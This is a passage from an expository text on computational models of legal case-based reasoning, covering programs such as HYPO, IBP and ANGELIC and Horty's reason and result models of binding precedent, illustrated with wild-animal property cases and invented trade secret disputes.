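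*Aarm Wrestling*, a later comparison of Stevens's model with the rule models, concludes that the best approach depends on one's goals and assumptions about law. For building a program, it is more useful to distinguish two stages. Before anyone has settled the factors, analogy between people and things is hard to avoid, but afterward, rules and comparisons of factors use much the same information.

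Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubted that a computer could manage the earlier stage in new situations, because it would need a written description of ordinary things such as mothers, teachers and vehicles. CYC, the most ambitious attempt to write one, had gone slowly. It began in 1984 and had close to a million axioms about the everyday world by the late 1990s, but its developers and their partners still had to add about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions for the first year of a single American defence research project.

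They also had an objection of principle. The two sides in *Carney* disagreed about how to classify a motor home, so the correct description of the world existed only after the court had chosen one. For both reasons, they concluded in 2019 that arguing such cases must remain a task for human lawyers. Their practical objection assumed that people would have to write the knowledge down as axioms, but language models learn it from ordinary text. The objection of principle applies however a program acquires its knowledge, because knowing a great deal about motor homes does not determine whether the law should treat one as a car or a house.

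## Legal purposes and the prediction of outcomes

Even when both sides agree on the factors, a court has to decide which side's factors matter more. If precedents are modeled as rules with priorities, a priority exists only where some court has already weighed those factors against each other. In 1993 Donald Berman, a law professor, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, argued that judges resolve the remaining conflicts by looking to the purposes of the law, which programs like HYPO did not represent. Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* retells and extends their argument.

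### A fox, some ducks and a shoal of fish

Berman and Hafner used three old cases about wild animals that American law schools teach in property courses.

- *Pierson v. Post* (New York, 1805) is the case of the fox hunter who lost because he had not gained possession of the animal. He was hunting for sport, on open land.
- In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (England, 1707), a pond owner made his living by luring wild ducks with decoys, shooting them and selling them. The defendant fired guns from his own land, out of malice, to scare the ducks away. The pond owner won.
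- In *Young v. Hitchens* (England, 1844), a fisherman had spread a net about half a mile long and had almost closed it when a rival sped into the gap and caught the fish inside. The rival won.

Suppose that *Young* is undecided and that *Pierson* and *Keeble* are precedents. In HYPO's three steps, the rival first cites *Pierson*, where the plaintiff had not caught the animal either. The fisherman answers that he was earning his living, unlike the fox hunter, and cites *Keeble*, which the plaintiff won without having caught the ducks. The rival replies that Keeble owned the pond, while the fisherman doesn't own the sea, and that the rival was competing for trade, not acting out of malice. The parties have raised all the relevant differences, but the factors do not determine whether these are enough to set *Keeble* aside.

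Berman and Hafner found the missing reasons in the judges' opinions. The court in *Pierson* wanted certainty, because hunting would become "a fertile source of quarrels and actions" if merely chasing an animal gave a hunter the right to sue. The court in *Keeble* wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the country's markets, and the pond owner's earnings showed that people valued it. That reason doesn't help either side in *Young*, because the same fish reach the market whichever boat lands them. That leaves certainty, which favours the rival, as it favoured the defendant in *Pierson*.

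Purposes also determine whether a difference counts for or against applying a rule. Bench-Capon repeats a story about a Polish railway station where a sign barred people with dogs from the stairway. The station master turned away a peasant with a bear on a leash, who protested that nobody could mistake his bear for a dog. A bear is bigger and fiercer than a dog, but those differences are reasons to refuse it only because the sign was meant to keep other passengers comfortable.

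People can disagree about purposes too. One judge in *Pierson* dissented because he thought killing foxes was useful and that the law should encourage it. Bench-Capon accepts that courts in different places and periods rank purposes differently. He claims only that a court can give reasons for its choice of precedent.

### From factors to an order among values

Bench-Capon and Sartor formalised this idea in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003). They call the social purposes "values" and link each factor to the value that a court promotes when it decides for the side the factor favours.

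| Factor | Favours | Value | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff did not possess the animal | Defendant | Less litigation | All three cases |
| The plaintiff was earning a living | Plaintiff | Productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| The plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Property | *Keeble* |
| The defendant was earning a living | Defendant | Productivity | *Young* |

Each side then builds a theory of the decided cases that also gives it the new one:

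1. Choose the precedents and the factors to describe them with. Each factor brings a defeasible rule, such as "if the plaintiff was earning a living, the plaintiff wins".
2. Combine rules that favour the same side, or drop conditions from a combined rule.
3. Where a precedent meets the conditions of two opposing rules, record a preference for the winner's rule.
4. Replace the factors in both rules with their values. The preference between the rules becomes a preference between values.
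5. Use the preferences between values to rank opposing rules that no court has yet compared.

The argument for the fisherman in *Young* needs only two of the four factors. Keeble was earning his living and won without possessing the ducks, so the rule about earning a living takes priority over the rule about possession, and productivity ranks above reducing litigation. The fisherman was also earning his living, so he should win.

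The rival can answer this in two ways. One is to take into account that Keeble was earning his living on his own land, so his victory shows only that productivity and property together outrank less litigation. *Keeble* then no longer decides *Young*, but no other precedent does either. The rival must assert without a precedent that less litigation outranks productivity on its own, and Bench-Capon and Sartor call such a preference arbitrary.

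The other way is to leave out the land and include the fact that the rival was earning a living too. A decision for the rival then promotes productivity and less litigation, while a decision for the fisherman promotes only productivity. If two values are better than one of them alone, the rival wins. According to Berman and Hafner, this seems to be how the judges in *Young* reasoned. No precedent supports this preference either, but it is much easier to accept. Bench-Capon and Sartor think it reasonable in many contexts but do not make it a general principle, because when two values are incompatible, promoting only one may be better than trying to promote both.

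They prefer theories that explain more precedents, contain no contradictory preferences and use fewer factors. Prakken separately took up Berman and Hafner's challenge in *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002), which applies his and Sartor's rules and priorities to cases about values.

Different rankings of values can also explain disagreements about written rules. Bench-Capon imagines three kinds of park, each with Hart's ban on vehicles. The main value is exercise in a recreation ground, relaxation in an ordinary park, and civic pride in a formal garden. Roller skates promote exercise but disturb people who are resting, so it makes sense to allow them in the recreation ground and may make sense to ban them as vehicles in the other two. A tank set up as a memorial, like Fuller's truck, does none of the harm the ban is meant to prevent in any of the three parks.

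### What the values add to the lock dispute

The rules taken from the two invented precedents did not decide Case N, the dispute over the lock. *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005) applied the 2003 model to trade secrets and linked CATO's 26 factors to five values: reasonable efforts to keep the secret, respect for confidentiality agreements, the worth of the information, the defendant's use of questionable methods, and the defendant's use of legitimate methods. Three of these values matter in Case N.

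| Case | Values on the plaintiff's side | Values on the defendant's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adhesive) | Reasonable efforts (F6), confidentiality (F4) | Reasonable efforts (F1) | Plaintiff |
| B (pump) | Reasonable efforts (F6) | Reasonable efforts (F1, F10), legitimate methods (F16) | Defendant |
| N (lock) | Reasonable efforts (F6), confidentiality (F21) | Reasonable efforts (F1), legitimate methods (F16) | Undecided |

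In A and in B, the winner had every value the loser had and one more. Neither precedent therefore shows how confidentiality ranks against legitimate methods, which is the comparison needed to decide N. So the model does not decide N, but it shows the choice the court has to make between protecting information that the defendant knew was confidential and leaving people free to learn whatever a product reveals.

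A real precedent could supply the ranking. The tavern owner who sued Jack Daniel's had all four of the factors in N, and the jury found for him. If the lock maker describes the tavern owner's case using only those four factors, confidentiality outranks legitimate methods and the lock maker wins. The manufacturer will add that the tavern owner's drink was unique (F15) and claim that he needed that factor to win. The rival in *Young* made the same kind of argument when he pointed out that Keeble was on his own land.

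The result also depends on how the analyst matched factors to values. For example, the manufacturer's knowledge (F21) counts towards respect for confidentiality agreements, although the manufacturer never made an agreement. Chorley and Bench-Capon also had to decide several things that the 2003 model leaves open. Two of these arise in the three cases here, namely whether two factors with the same value carry more weight than one, and what to do when both sides have a factor for the same value.

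### IBP and SMILE: predicting issue by issue

HYPO and CATO do not predict which side will win a case. IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), which Stefanie Brüninghaus built with Ashley, predicts the winner from the structure of trade secret law and the record of past cases, without using values.

The structure comes from a model statute and from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. It joins CATO's five separate issues into one test. The plaintiff must win on both value and secrecy, and must also show either improper means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP assigns CATO's factors to these issues and works through them:

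1. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
2. If they conflict, IBP retrieves the past cases that have the same factors on that issue. If one side won all of them, it wins the issue.
3. If the results are mixed, IBP adopts the hypothesis that the side with more wins should win again, and tries to explain away the exceptions. An exception doesn't count if it contains a very strong factor, called a knockout factor, that the new case lacks.
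4. If an exception remains unexplained, IBP abstains on the issue.
5. IBP combines the results for the issues according to the structure of the law.

Bench-Capon's survey of case-based programs defines a knockout factor as one that involves behaviour trade secret law typically condemns or encourages, and that raises the favoured side's chance of winning by at least 80 per cent over the baseline. A weak factor raises that chance by less than 20 per cent, and IBP ignores an issue if all the factors on it are weak.

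In N, the confidential relationship is in dispute because the lock maker disclosed its secret in negotiations (F1) but the manufacturer knew that it was confidential (F21). Among the real cases, *Boeing*, *Goldberg* and the tavern owner's claim have both factors, and the plaintiff won all three. On those cases alone, the lock maker wins this issue. It also wins the issue of its efforts to keep the secret.

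The remaining issue is whether the information was valuable, and the only factor relevant to it is reverse engineering (F16). If F16 is an ordinary factor, the manufacturer wins that issue and the case. If it is weak, IBP ignores the issue and the lock maker wins. IBP's prediction therefore depends on how often defendants have won when F16 was present. An advocate can't dispute that percentage the way she can dispute why reverse engineering should matter.

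IBP needs a person to read each case and mark its factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley's other program, SMILE (SMart Index LEarner), was meant to do this automatically. It used text classification to find CATO's factors in short case summaries and passed them to IBP. IBP's method stayed the same, so any fall in accuracy would come mainly from SMILE's errors in identifying factors.

### AGATHA, ANGELIC and VJAP

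Chorley and Bench-Capon began with CATE, an editor in which a user builds a theory of values by hand and the program checks it for contradictions and runs it on the cases. Their later program, AGATHA, builds the theory automatically, starting from an empty one and adding cases, factors and preferences one at a time. It scores each result by how many cases it explains and how simple it is, and stops when no further addition gives a better theory.

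The number of possible theories grows quickly, so AGATHA can search them in several ways. Brute force examines every possibility, while A* extends the most promising partial theory first. Another method treats the search as a game in which each party tries to improve on the other's theory. According to Bench-Capon's survey, AGATHA produced better theories than people had built with CATE. Unlike IBP, AGATHA also works in areas of law that have no accepted list of issues.

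ANGELIC, the method that Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues used to turn CATO's factor hierarchy into a program that decides cases, has people write the theory. It is a tree with the verdict at the top, the issues below it and the factors at the bottom. Each point in the tree has an acceptance condition, a list of tests that the program applies in order until one succeeds. For the issue of efforts to keep the secret, the tests are:

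1. Reject if the plaintiff took no security measures (F19).
2. Reject if the plaintiff waived confidentiality (F23).
3. Reject if the plaintiff disclosed the secret in a public forum (F27), unless it had protected the secret in its dealings with outsiders.
4. Accept if the plaintiff took security measures (F6).
5. Accept if the plaintiff protected the secret in its dealings with the defendant.
6. Otherwise reject.

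The final test acts as a burden of proof, because it determines who loses when the case contains no relevant factor. In N, the lock maker passes the fourth test. It also establishes a confidential relationship, because the manufacturer knew the mechanism was confidential. But the program finds for the manufacturer, because the first version of the tree gave plaintiffs no way to overcome reverse engineering. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues later added exceptions for unique products and for defendants who used restricted materials, but neither applies to N.

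Precedents influence the program's verdict only through the people who write its tests. The tree could still help an advocate find a precedent for a particular point, because the program records which points it accepted in each past case.

A second version, described in *ANGELIC Secrets* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016), replaced yes-or-no factors with positions on seven scales from 0 (best for the defendant) to 10 (best for the plaintiff). On the scale for how available the information was, reverse engineering is at 3 and information obtainable elsewhere is at 0. Reverse engineering therefore still helps the defendant but no longer settles the case automatically.

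Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, examined how a later version of the tree reached its results. Of 37 points in the tree, 23 only checked whether one or both of two conditions held, and seven compared a degree with a threshold. Two contained exceptions that followed from the meaning of words. Only five depended on ranking or balancing values. One of these weighed the defendant's questionable methods against how easily it could have got the information honestly. For example, a court might overlook a mild deception if the information was on Wikipedia.

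They also found that the preferences need not be consistent across the whole tree. This differs substantially from the 2003 model, in which one order of values resolved every conflict. Berman and Hafner may still be right that judges need purposes to settle hard conflicts, but in trade secret law most steps to a verdict seem to depend on the structure of the rules and on how much of something is enough.

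VJAP (Value Judgment-based Argumentative Prediction), by Matthias Grabmair, learns from past cases how to balance competing values. It builds a network of arguments for both sides, including analogies to how earlier courts balanced the same values. Numerical weights represent how strongly each fact helps or harms a value, and VJAP repeatedly adjusts them to fit the outcomes of decided cases. It then uses the arguments to calculate its confidence in each side, predicts the winner and writes out the arguments. A person can read these arguments, but their strength depends on weights that were fitted to past outcomes and that no court has endorsed.

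### The scores, and the cases behind them

The results for HYPO, CATO and IBP in this table come from Bench-Capon's survey, and the others from the two ANGELIC evaluations. In every test, people had marked the factors beforehand.

| Program | Cases | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO, adapted to predict | 184 | 68% | 50 |
| CATO, adapted to predict | 184 | 77% | 22 |
| IBP | 184 | 92% | 1 |
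| AGATHA, A* search | 32 | 91% | 0 |
| AGATHA, brute force | 32 | 94% | 0 |
| ANGELIC, first version | 32 | 78% | 0 |
| ANGELIC, after revision | 32 | 97% | 0 |
| ANGELIC Secrets, first version | 32 | 91% | 0 |
| ANGELIC Secrets, after revision | 32 | 97% | 0 |

The scores in the two halves of the table are not comparable because they come from different sets of cases. IBP was tested on 184 cases, 148 from CATO and 36 more that its builders analysed. (It scored almost the same on the 186 cases in the 2003 evaluation, which Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues quote.) Most of the case analyses never became public, so the later programs used the 32 that Chorley could collect. Each prediction therefore changes their scores by about three percentage points. The plaintiff won 22 of the 32 cases, so a program that always chose the plaintiff would have scored 69 per cent.

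HYPO scored low mostly because the test counted its abstentions as failures. When it did make a prediction, it was right 93 per cent of the time, about as often as IBP. IBP improved on HYPO by predicting outcomes for nearly every case without a much higher error rate.

The revised ANGELIC scores don't show how well the program would do on new cases, because Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues revised it after reading the opinions in the cases it got wrong, then scored it on the same 32 cases. Adding exceptions for reverse engineering raised the number of cases it got right from 25 to 29, and changing the factors recorded for two cases raised it to 31. They acknowledged that they would need a fairly large set of new cases to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the program to the peculiarities of its examples. AGATHA's results raise a similar question, because it selects theories for explaining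 decided cases, and only cases kept out of the search can test those theories fairly.

According to Bench-Capon, IBP predicted close to 70 per cent of cases correctly when SMILE extracted the factors from text, about 20 points below its accuracy with factors marked by people. The summaries omitted phrases that gave away the outcome, but they used the language of the court's decision, so predicting from documents written before a decision would probably have been harder. A program reported in the British news in 2016 predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy, but it had the same advantage because it used the text of published judgments.

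### What a correct prediction shows

The survey also gives the score of a rule-learning program that used only the lists of factors and the outcomes, with no information about issues or arguments. It got 88 per cent of IBP's cases right, four points below IBP. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the factors, which people chose and marked while reading the opinions.

The analysts who recorded the factors in these cases knew who had won. In *Space Aero v. Darling*, they had recorded that the plaintiff took no security measures, and ANGELIC predicted a win for the defendant. But the court had found the plaintiff's precautions reasonable and ruled in its favour. When Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues corrected the factor, and added that the defendants knew the information was confidential, the revised ANGELIC Secrets predicted the outcome correctly. The correction was justified, but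 it used findings that a lawyer advising the parties before the trial would not have had.

A prediction can also be correct for a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. In one of the 32 cases, a claim over secrets of the Church of Scientology, the defendant won. The first version of ANGELIC predicted this because competitors already knew the information (F20), and under the program's tests such information can't be a trade secret. But according to a newspaper report quoted in *ANGELIC Secrets*, the appeal court ruled that the state's law protected economic secrets and not religious ones. The second program, which treated F20 as a matter of degree and had no factor covering the issue the court relied on, wrongly predicted a win for the plaintiff.

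Accuracy on decided cases also can't distinguish between theories that predict the same outcome in all of them. The rival's two theories of *Young* both explain the decisions about the fox, the ducks and the fish. Now suppose that Keeble had been hunting on common land, with all else the same. Under the theory that the land mattered, Keeble loses, because less litigation outranks productivity alone. Under the theory that the land was irrelevant and the defendant's livelihood was decisive, Keeble wins, because Hickeringill, the defendant, was not earning a living. A test of whether a program reasons well would need invented cases like this one, which HYPO could construct and most of its successors could not.

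## When a precedent binds: the result and reason models

A program like IBP can predict who will probably win case N, the dispute over the lock, but the judge in N needs to know whether the earlier decisions leave her any choice. The philosopher John Horty has worked on that question since 2004. His best-known answer, the reason model of 2011, develops Lamond's idea that a precedent records how a court weighed the reasons before it. In 2012 Horty and Bench-Capon connected the model with HYPO, CATO and their successors. Bench-Capon credits Prakken and Sartor's translation of precedents into rules and priorities with making such accounts possible.

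### If every court may rewrite the rule

Jaffey's *Authority in the Common Law* describes the widely held view that the common law is a body of rules that courts lay down, and that the ratio of a case is the rule its court laid down. Suppose the court in case A ruled for the adhesives company because the company had taken security measures (F6). On this view, the rule of A is that a plaintiff who took security measures wins.

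Suppose also that case B came later. The pump maker had guarded its drawings too, but the court ruled against it because anyone could learn the design by taking the pump apart (F16). Lawyers would say that this court distinguished A, but in effect it changed A's rule to "a plaintiff who took security measures wins, unless reverse engineering would reveal the information". If every court can rewrite the rule when it dislikes the result, it is hard to see how the rule constrains anyone. Horty (2025) starts from this problem in *The Logic of Precedent*. Earlier decisions are supposed to constrain later courts but also leave them free to deal with new situations creatively.

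Alexander, who with Emily Sherwin has defended the rule view most firmly, gives up the freedom to distinguish. If a later case meets the rule's conditions, the court must apply the rule or, if it has the power, overrule it. On this view the court in B overruled A, whatever it said it was doing. The position is clear and gives people something definite to rely on, but it doesn't fit the practice of lower courts, which distinguish decisions they can't overrule.

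Most theorists let courts modify a precedent's rule only within the usual limits on distinguishing. A court may only add conditions, and the new rule must still give the same result in the precedent case. But a court that changes a rule presumably thinks the change is an improvement, and it isn't obvious why only improvements of this kind should be allowed.

On Lamond's account, the court in A judged that the security measures outweighed the disclosure in negotiations (F1), and it made no rule that the court in B had to rewrite. The court in B had a further reason that the court in A never weighed, so it could decide the other way and still accept that A was right.

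### A fact situation, a reason and an outcome

Horty made this idea exact. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the definitions as follows.

A case consists of a fact situation X, a reason R and an outcome. X is the set of factors present in the case. R is the set of factors on which the court relied, all of which must belong to X and favour the winner.

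Call the losing side's factors in the case L. The court decided that R was enough to outweigh everything in L. If so, any set of factors for the same winner that includes R is also enough, and it also outweighs any smaller part of L. The case therefore sets a whole family of priorities:

> U < V whenever U ⊆ L and R ⊆ V

Here U is a set of factors favoring the losing side, V is a set favoring the winning side, and "U < V" means V outranks U. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".

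A case base is inconsistent if its cases together yield both U < V and V < U for some sets U and V. A court may decide a new case for one side on a particular reason if adding that decision keeps the case base consistent. If only one side can win in this way, the court must decide for that side.

In A, the reason is F6 and the losing side's only factor is F1. So F6 outranks F1, and so does any larger set containing F6, such as F6 with a signed agreement (F4). The court in A did not rely on the buyer's signed agreement, so it does not affect the priorities. In B, the reason is F16 and the losing side's only factor is F6, so F16 outranks F6. The other two defendant factors in B, disclosure in negotiations and disclosure to outsiders (F10), do not affect the priorities either. A and B are consistent because A's priority is between F6 and F1, while B's is between F16 and F6.

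### Six ways to decide N

In N, F6 and F21 (the manufacturer knew the mechanism was confidential) favour the lock maker, and F1 and F16 favour the manufacturer. The court can give either or both of the winner's factors as its reason, so there are three possible decisions for each side.

| Winner in N | Reason | Priority the decision would set | Conflicting precedent | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
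| Lock maker | F6 | F6 over F1 and F16 | B, where F16 outranks F6 | No |
| Lock maker | F21 | F21 over F1 and F16 | None | Yes |
| Lock maker | F6 and F21 | F6 with F21 over F1 and F16 | None | Yes |
| Manufacturer | F1 | F1 over F6 and F21 | A, where F6 outranks F1 | No |
| Manufacturer | F16 | F16 over F6 and F21 | None | Yes |
| Manufacturer | F1 and F16 | F1 with F16 over F6 and F21 | None | Yes |

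In the first row, the lock maker wins because of its security measures alone, so F6 outweighs both of the manufacturer's factors together and therefore each of them separately. F6 then outranks F16, which contradicts B. The fourth row fails in the same way. If the manufacturer wins on the disclosure alone, F1 outranks F6, which contradicts A.

In the second row, the court relies on the manufacturer's knowledge (F21). No earlier court has weighed F21 against anything, so no existing priority prevents this. The court distinguishes B because the pump maker's opponent did not have that knowledge. In the fifth row, the court relies on reverse engineering and so distinguishes A, where reverse engineering was impossible.

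The precedents therefore allow the court to decide N for either side, but restrict the reasons it can give. The lock maker can win only on a reason that includes F21, and the manufacturer only on one that includes F16. The lock maker's lawyer should spend her time on the internal messages that show what the manufacturer knew, because without them she cannot win on the locked drawings.

Prakken proved that, for a consistent case base, there is a quick way to find out whether the court has a choice. It must decide for a side if there is some precedent that side won and two things hold:

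- The new case has every factor in the precedent's reason.
- The new case has no factor for the other side that the precedent lacked.

If both conditions hold, all of the other side's factors were also present in the precedent, where they lost to R. A decision for the other side would have to rank some of those same factors above R. If at least one condition fails for every such precedent, the court can give all of the other side's factors as its reason without contradicting any precedent.

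One additional factor keeps each precedent from binding N. N has the factor that decided A, but it also has F16, which A lacked. It has the factor that decided B, but it also has F21, which B lacked.

The same test removes the oddity in Prakken and Sartor's translation, where a manufacturer that had signed an agreement could not use reverse engineering to distinguish A. In the reason model the manufacturer can, because reverse engineering (F16) is a factor for the defendant that A lacked.

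### The bakery, and the result model

In another invented case, a bakery keeps a recipe locked away but explains it to a supermarket during supply talks. The supermarket signs nothing, there is no evidence that it knew the recipe was confidential, and nobody could work out the recipe from the bread. The supermarket then starts baking the loaf itself. Only factors F6 and F1 apply.

Under the reason model, the bakery must win. The supermarket's only possible reason is F1, and deciding for it on that reason would rank F1 above F6, contrary to A. Prakken's test gives the same result, because the bakery has the factor that decided A and the supermarket has no factor that A's defendant lacked.

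Horty's result model, by contrast, replaces the reason the court stated with all the factors that favoured the winner, so the reason in A becomes F4 and F6 together. A precedent then binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the same side, which is why Horty now prefers to call this the *a fortiori* model. The bakery has no signed agreement, so its case is weaker than the adhesives company's and the court may decide either way.

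Mullins links the result model to the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who held that a case's ratio consists of the facts the court treated as material, together with the outcome. On that view, a judge's stated reasons help later readers identify the material facts but are not themselves binding.

N is free under both models, though the result model finds more differences between N and the precedents than the reason model does. These are the same four differences that HYPO and CATO found. HYPO also ranked B as more on point than A, but Prakken's comparison does not rank the two. He proved that when a new case differs from two precedents decided for opposite sides, neither set of differences contains the other.

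The six factors can occur in 64 combinations, which makes it possible to count how much each model settles:

| | Combinations A settles for the plaintiff | Combinations B settles for the defendant | Neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason model | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| Result model | 4 | 2 | 58 |

B settles so little under the result model because its defendant had three factors in its favor, and a later defendant would need all of them. In general, the more factors a reason contains, the fewer later cases it covers. A court can therefore include more factors in its reason to leave later courts freer, or fewer to settle more of the law.

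Deciding N will raise the number of combinations settled under the reason model from 16 to 28 if the lock maker wins on F21 alone, but only to 20 if it wins on F6 and F21 together. The difference matters for a later plaintiff who has no security measures and whose product reveals the secret, but whose opponent knew of the secret. That plaintiff must win if N was decided on F21 alone, while the court could decide either way if N was decided on both factors.

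Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, express the same constraint as conditions on a classifier. The classifier assigns each possible combination of factors to the plaintiff, to the defendant or to neither. Its output must not change when the winner gains a factor or the loser loses one, and it must give the precedent's outcome to the combination of the court's reason with all the losing side's factors. For A and B, that means F6 with F1 must go to the plaintiff, and F16 with F6 to the defendant. Liu and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists exactly when the case base is consistent. They suggest that their approach could help people to analyse opaque programs that predict outcomes. It would reveal whether a program contradicts the precedents, but not whether it resolves the open cases well.

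### Why narrowing rules gives the same answers

Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) presents two models of precedent that seem quite different and proves them equivalent. In the reason model, courts respect the priorities among reasons set by earlier decisions. In the other, a court that decides against an earlier rule covering its case narrows that rule by adding its own reason as an exception. Under the traditional limits, it may do so only if the narrowed rule still gives the right result in the earlier case.

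N shows how the two tests match. A's rule is "if F6, the plaintiff wins", and B's is "if F16, the defendant wins". Both rules apply to N, so whichever side wins, the court has to narrow one of them.

| Decision in N | Narrowed rule | Does it still give the earlier result? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer wins on F16 | A: if F6 and not F16, the plaintiff wins | Yes, because A lacks F16 |
| Manufacturer wins on F1 | A: if F6 and not F1, the plaintiff wins | No, because A has F1 |
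| Lock maker wins on F21 | B: if F16 and not F21, the defendant wins | Yes, because B lacks F21 |
| Lock maker wins on F6 | B: if F16 and not F6, the defendant wins | No, because B has F6 |

The two decisions that fail here are the same two that failed the test of priorities, for a reason that applies generally. Suppose a precedent was decided for reason R, and a later case was decided for the other side for reason Q. If R is present in the later case, the old rule covers it, so the later court adds the exception "unless Q". This exception changes the precedent's result only if Q was also present in the precedent.

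If Q was present in the precedent, it lost to R there, so R outranks Q. But R was present in the later case and lost to Q, so Q outranks R, and the two decisions contradict each other. The converse also holds. Two cases can set contradictory priorities only if each court's reason was present in the other case, and then the exception would always have blocked the precedent's result.

This explains the limits on changing a rule, which had seemed arbitrary. A court contradicts an earlier weighing of reasons exactly when it breaks those limits. Horty concludes that courts are better understood as building a shared order of priority among reasons, case by case, than as making and amending rules.

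The proof shows that two descriptions of distinguishing agree. Alexander could accept this and still deny that judges ought to have the power those descriptions give them. The proof also doesn't explain why a judge should respect an earlier weighing that she thinks is mistaken. But it does answer the complaint that a power to distinguish leaves a precedent with no force, because after A and B courts still have no choice in 16 of the 64 combinations.

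### When the court's reason is unclear

These verdicts depend on the reasons assigned to A and B. If the court in A had relied on the signed agreement, the manufacturer could win N on the disclosure alone and the supermarket could beat the bakery. If the court in B had relied on the disclosure to outside workshops, the lock maker could win N on its security measures alone.

In practice, later courts often have to reconstruct the ratio. A court may also give more than one sufficient reason, and Adam Rigoni has modified the model to allow a case to have several rules.

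Mullins concentrates on a harder problem, where the earlier court stated its reason clearly and a later court reads further conditions into it. He calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The supermarket would argue that the court in A can't have meant that security measures are enough by themselves. The buyer in A had signed an agreement, so the supermarket would say that the true reason was F4 and F6 together. On that reading, A no longer covers the bakery.

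Courts sometimes narrow the rule of an earlier case. Under the old English doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable to a worker injured by a colleague. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the earlier cases as limited to colleagues engaged in the same activity. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme version, in which a court confines a case to its particular facts.

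Mullins proves that if courts may enlarge a precedent's reason without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Each court can add factors until the reason contains every factor that favoured the winner, so the stated reason no longer constrains later courts. This is awkward for Horty, because his two models differ mainly in the role they give the stated reason.

Horty replies that restrictive reinterpretation, which he calls negative distinguishing, is a way of overruling a precedent without admitting it, and so not a form of distinguishing. Lamond counts it as the second common way of distinguishing, but thinks that for most purposes it doesn't matter how we classify it.

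Horty's argument is stronger, because distinguishing adds priorities without removing any, while adding F4 to the reason in A removes some. Adding F4 also cuts the number of combinations that A settles from eight to four, and overruling A completely would cut it to zero. Mullins accepts this contrast and calls restrictive reinterpretation "constrained overruling", since the later court must still respect the facts and outcome of the old case. He would generally limit it to courts with the power to overrule.

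He also thinks repetition protects a ratio. In his example, an airline refuses to carry passengers' animals, and the passengers claim discrimination. One passenger's assistance dog was on a leash. A second passenger's was not, but she had bought it a ticket. Both dogs posed a safety or hygiene risk, and both passengers won because their dogs were assistance animals. A third passenger's assistance dog poses the same risk but has no leash or ticket.

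To rule for the airline, the court would have to add the leash to the reason for the first decision and the ticket to the reason for the second, although both courts gave the same reason. Mullins considers a rule against this. A court that adds a factor to the reason in one case would have to add the same factor in every case that has the same reason and at least one opposing factor in common. The court could not do that here, because the second dog had no leash and the first had no ticket.

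Mullins prefers to treat this as a demand for coherence, not as a strict legal limit, because a strict limit would let a reason bind beyond the facts of the cases that applied it. Either way, the protection grows with the number of decisions, so it doesn't help the bakery, which has only A to rely on.

### Absent factors, and factors that change sides

The supermarket could instead leave the reason in A unchanged and argue that the lack of a signed agreement is itself a factor in its favour. The bakery's case would then contain a defendant factor that A lacked, so the supermarket could distinguish A in the ordinary way.

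CATO's list already contains one such pair, F6 (the plaintiff took security measures) and F19 (it took none), but it has no factor for the lack of an agreement. Mullins warns against adding such opposites automatically. Treating a record that doesn't mention an agreement as proof that there was none requires a closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded did not happen. And some absences, such as the absence of a bribe, favor neither side. Prakken reports that Horty suggests deciding factor by factor whether to add an opposite. That is sensible, but it means that whoever draws up the list of factors decides whether the bakery must win.

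The length of the factor list also matters, because the models do not measure how important a difference is. Any new factor favoring the side that lost the precedent, however slight, frees a later court from it, which was also a problem with Lamond's account. The formal version rules out differences that favor the winning side, but not small ones that favor the loser. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations, of which A settles 8,192. Describing cases in more detail gives later courts more ways to distinguish a precedent, although these figures exaggerate the problem because most combinations never occur and a real case has only a handful of factors.

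The models also assume that a factor always favours the same side. Suppose the supermarket did sign a nondisclosure agreement, but the agreement lists the confidential items and leaves out the recipe. F4 is then literally present. The bakery's case now has exactly the same factors as A, so the bakery must win even under the result model. But the supermarket could argue that the agreement favours its side, because the parties listed their secrets and the recipe was not among them.

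The natural reply is that the analyst chose the wrong factor. An agreement that omits the information is a different fact from one that covers it, and should be listed as a separate factor favouring the defendant. This saves the definitions but leaves the hard part to the analyst, who has to see that this agreement is unlike the one in A before the model can treat them differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought that this step depended on analogy, not rules. When a factor comes in degrees, it can be even harder to tell which side it favours. Prakken observes that people often cannot say whether a particular value on a scale counts for or against the outcome, although they can usually say which direction of change would help each side.

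## Binding precedent with degrees, issues, hierarchies and conflicts

In the reason model a factor is either present or absent, every factor bears directly on who wins, and no two precedents contradict each other. Real courts break all three assumptions, so researchers have tried to relax each one. Each time, they have had to reconsider how much of an earlier decision binds later courts.

### Degrees

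Horty extended the model to dimensions in 2017. Atkinson and Bench-Capon retell his main example in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*. It is about fiscal domicile, the country where a person is liable to tax. A taxpayer has lived abroad for 36 months, and the court finds that his domicile has changed because he was away for more than a year. A second taxpayer has been away for 18 months. The second court wants a stricter standard and finds no change, because he was away for less than two years.

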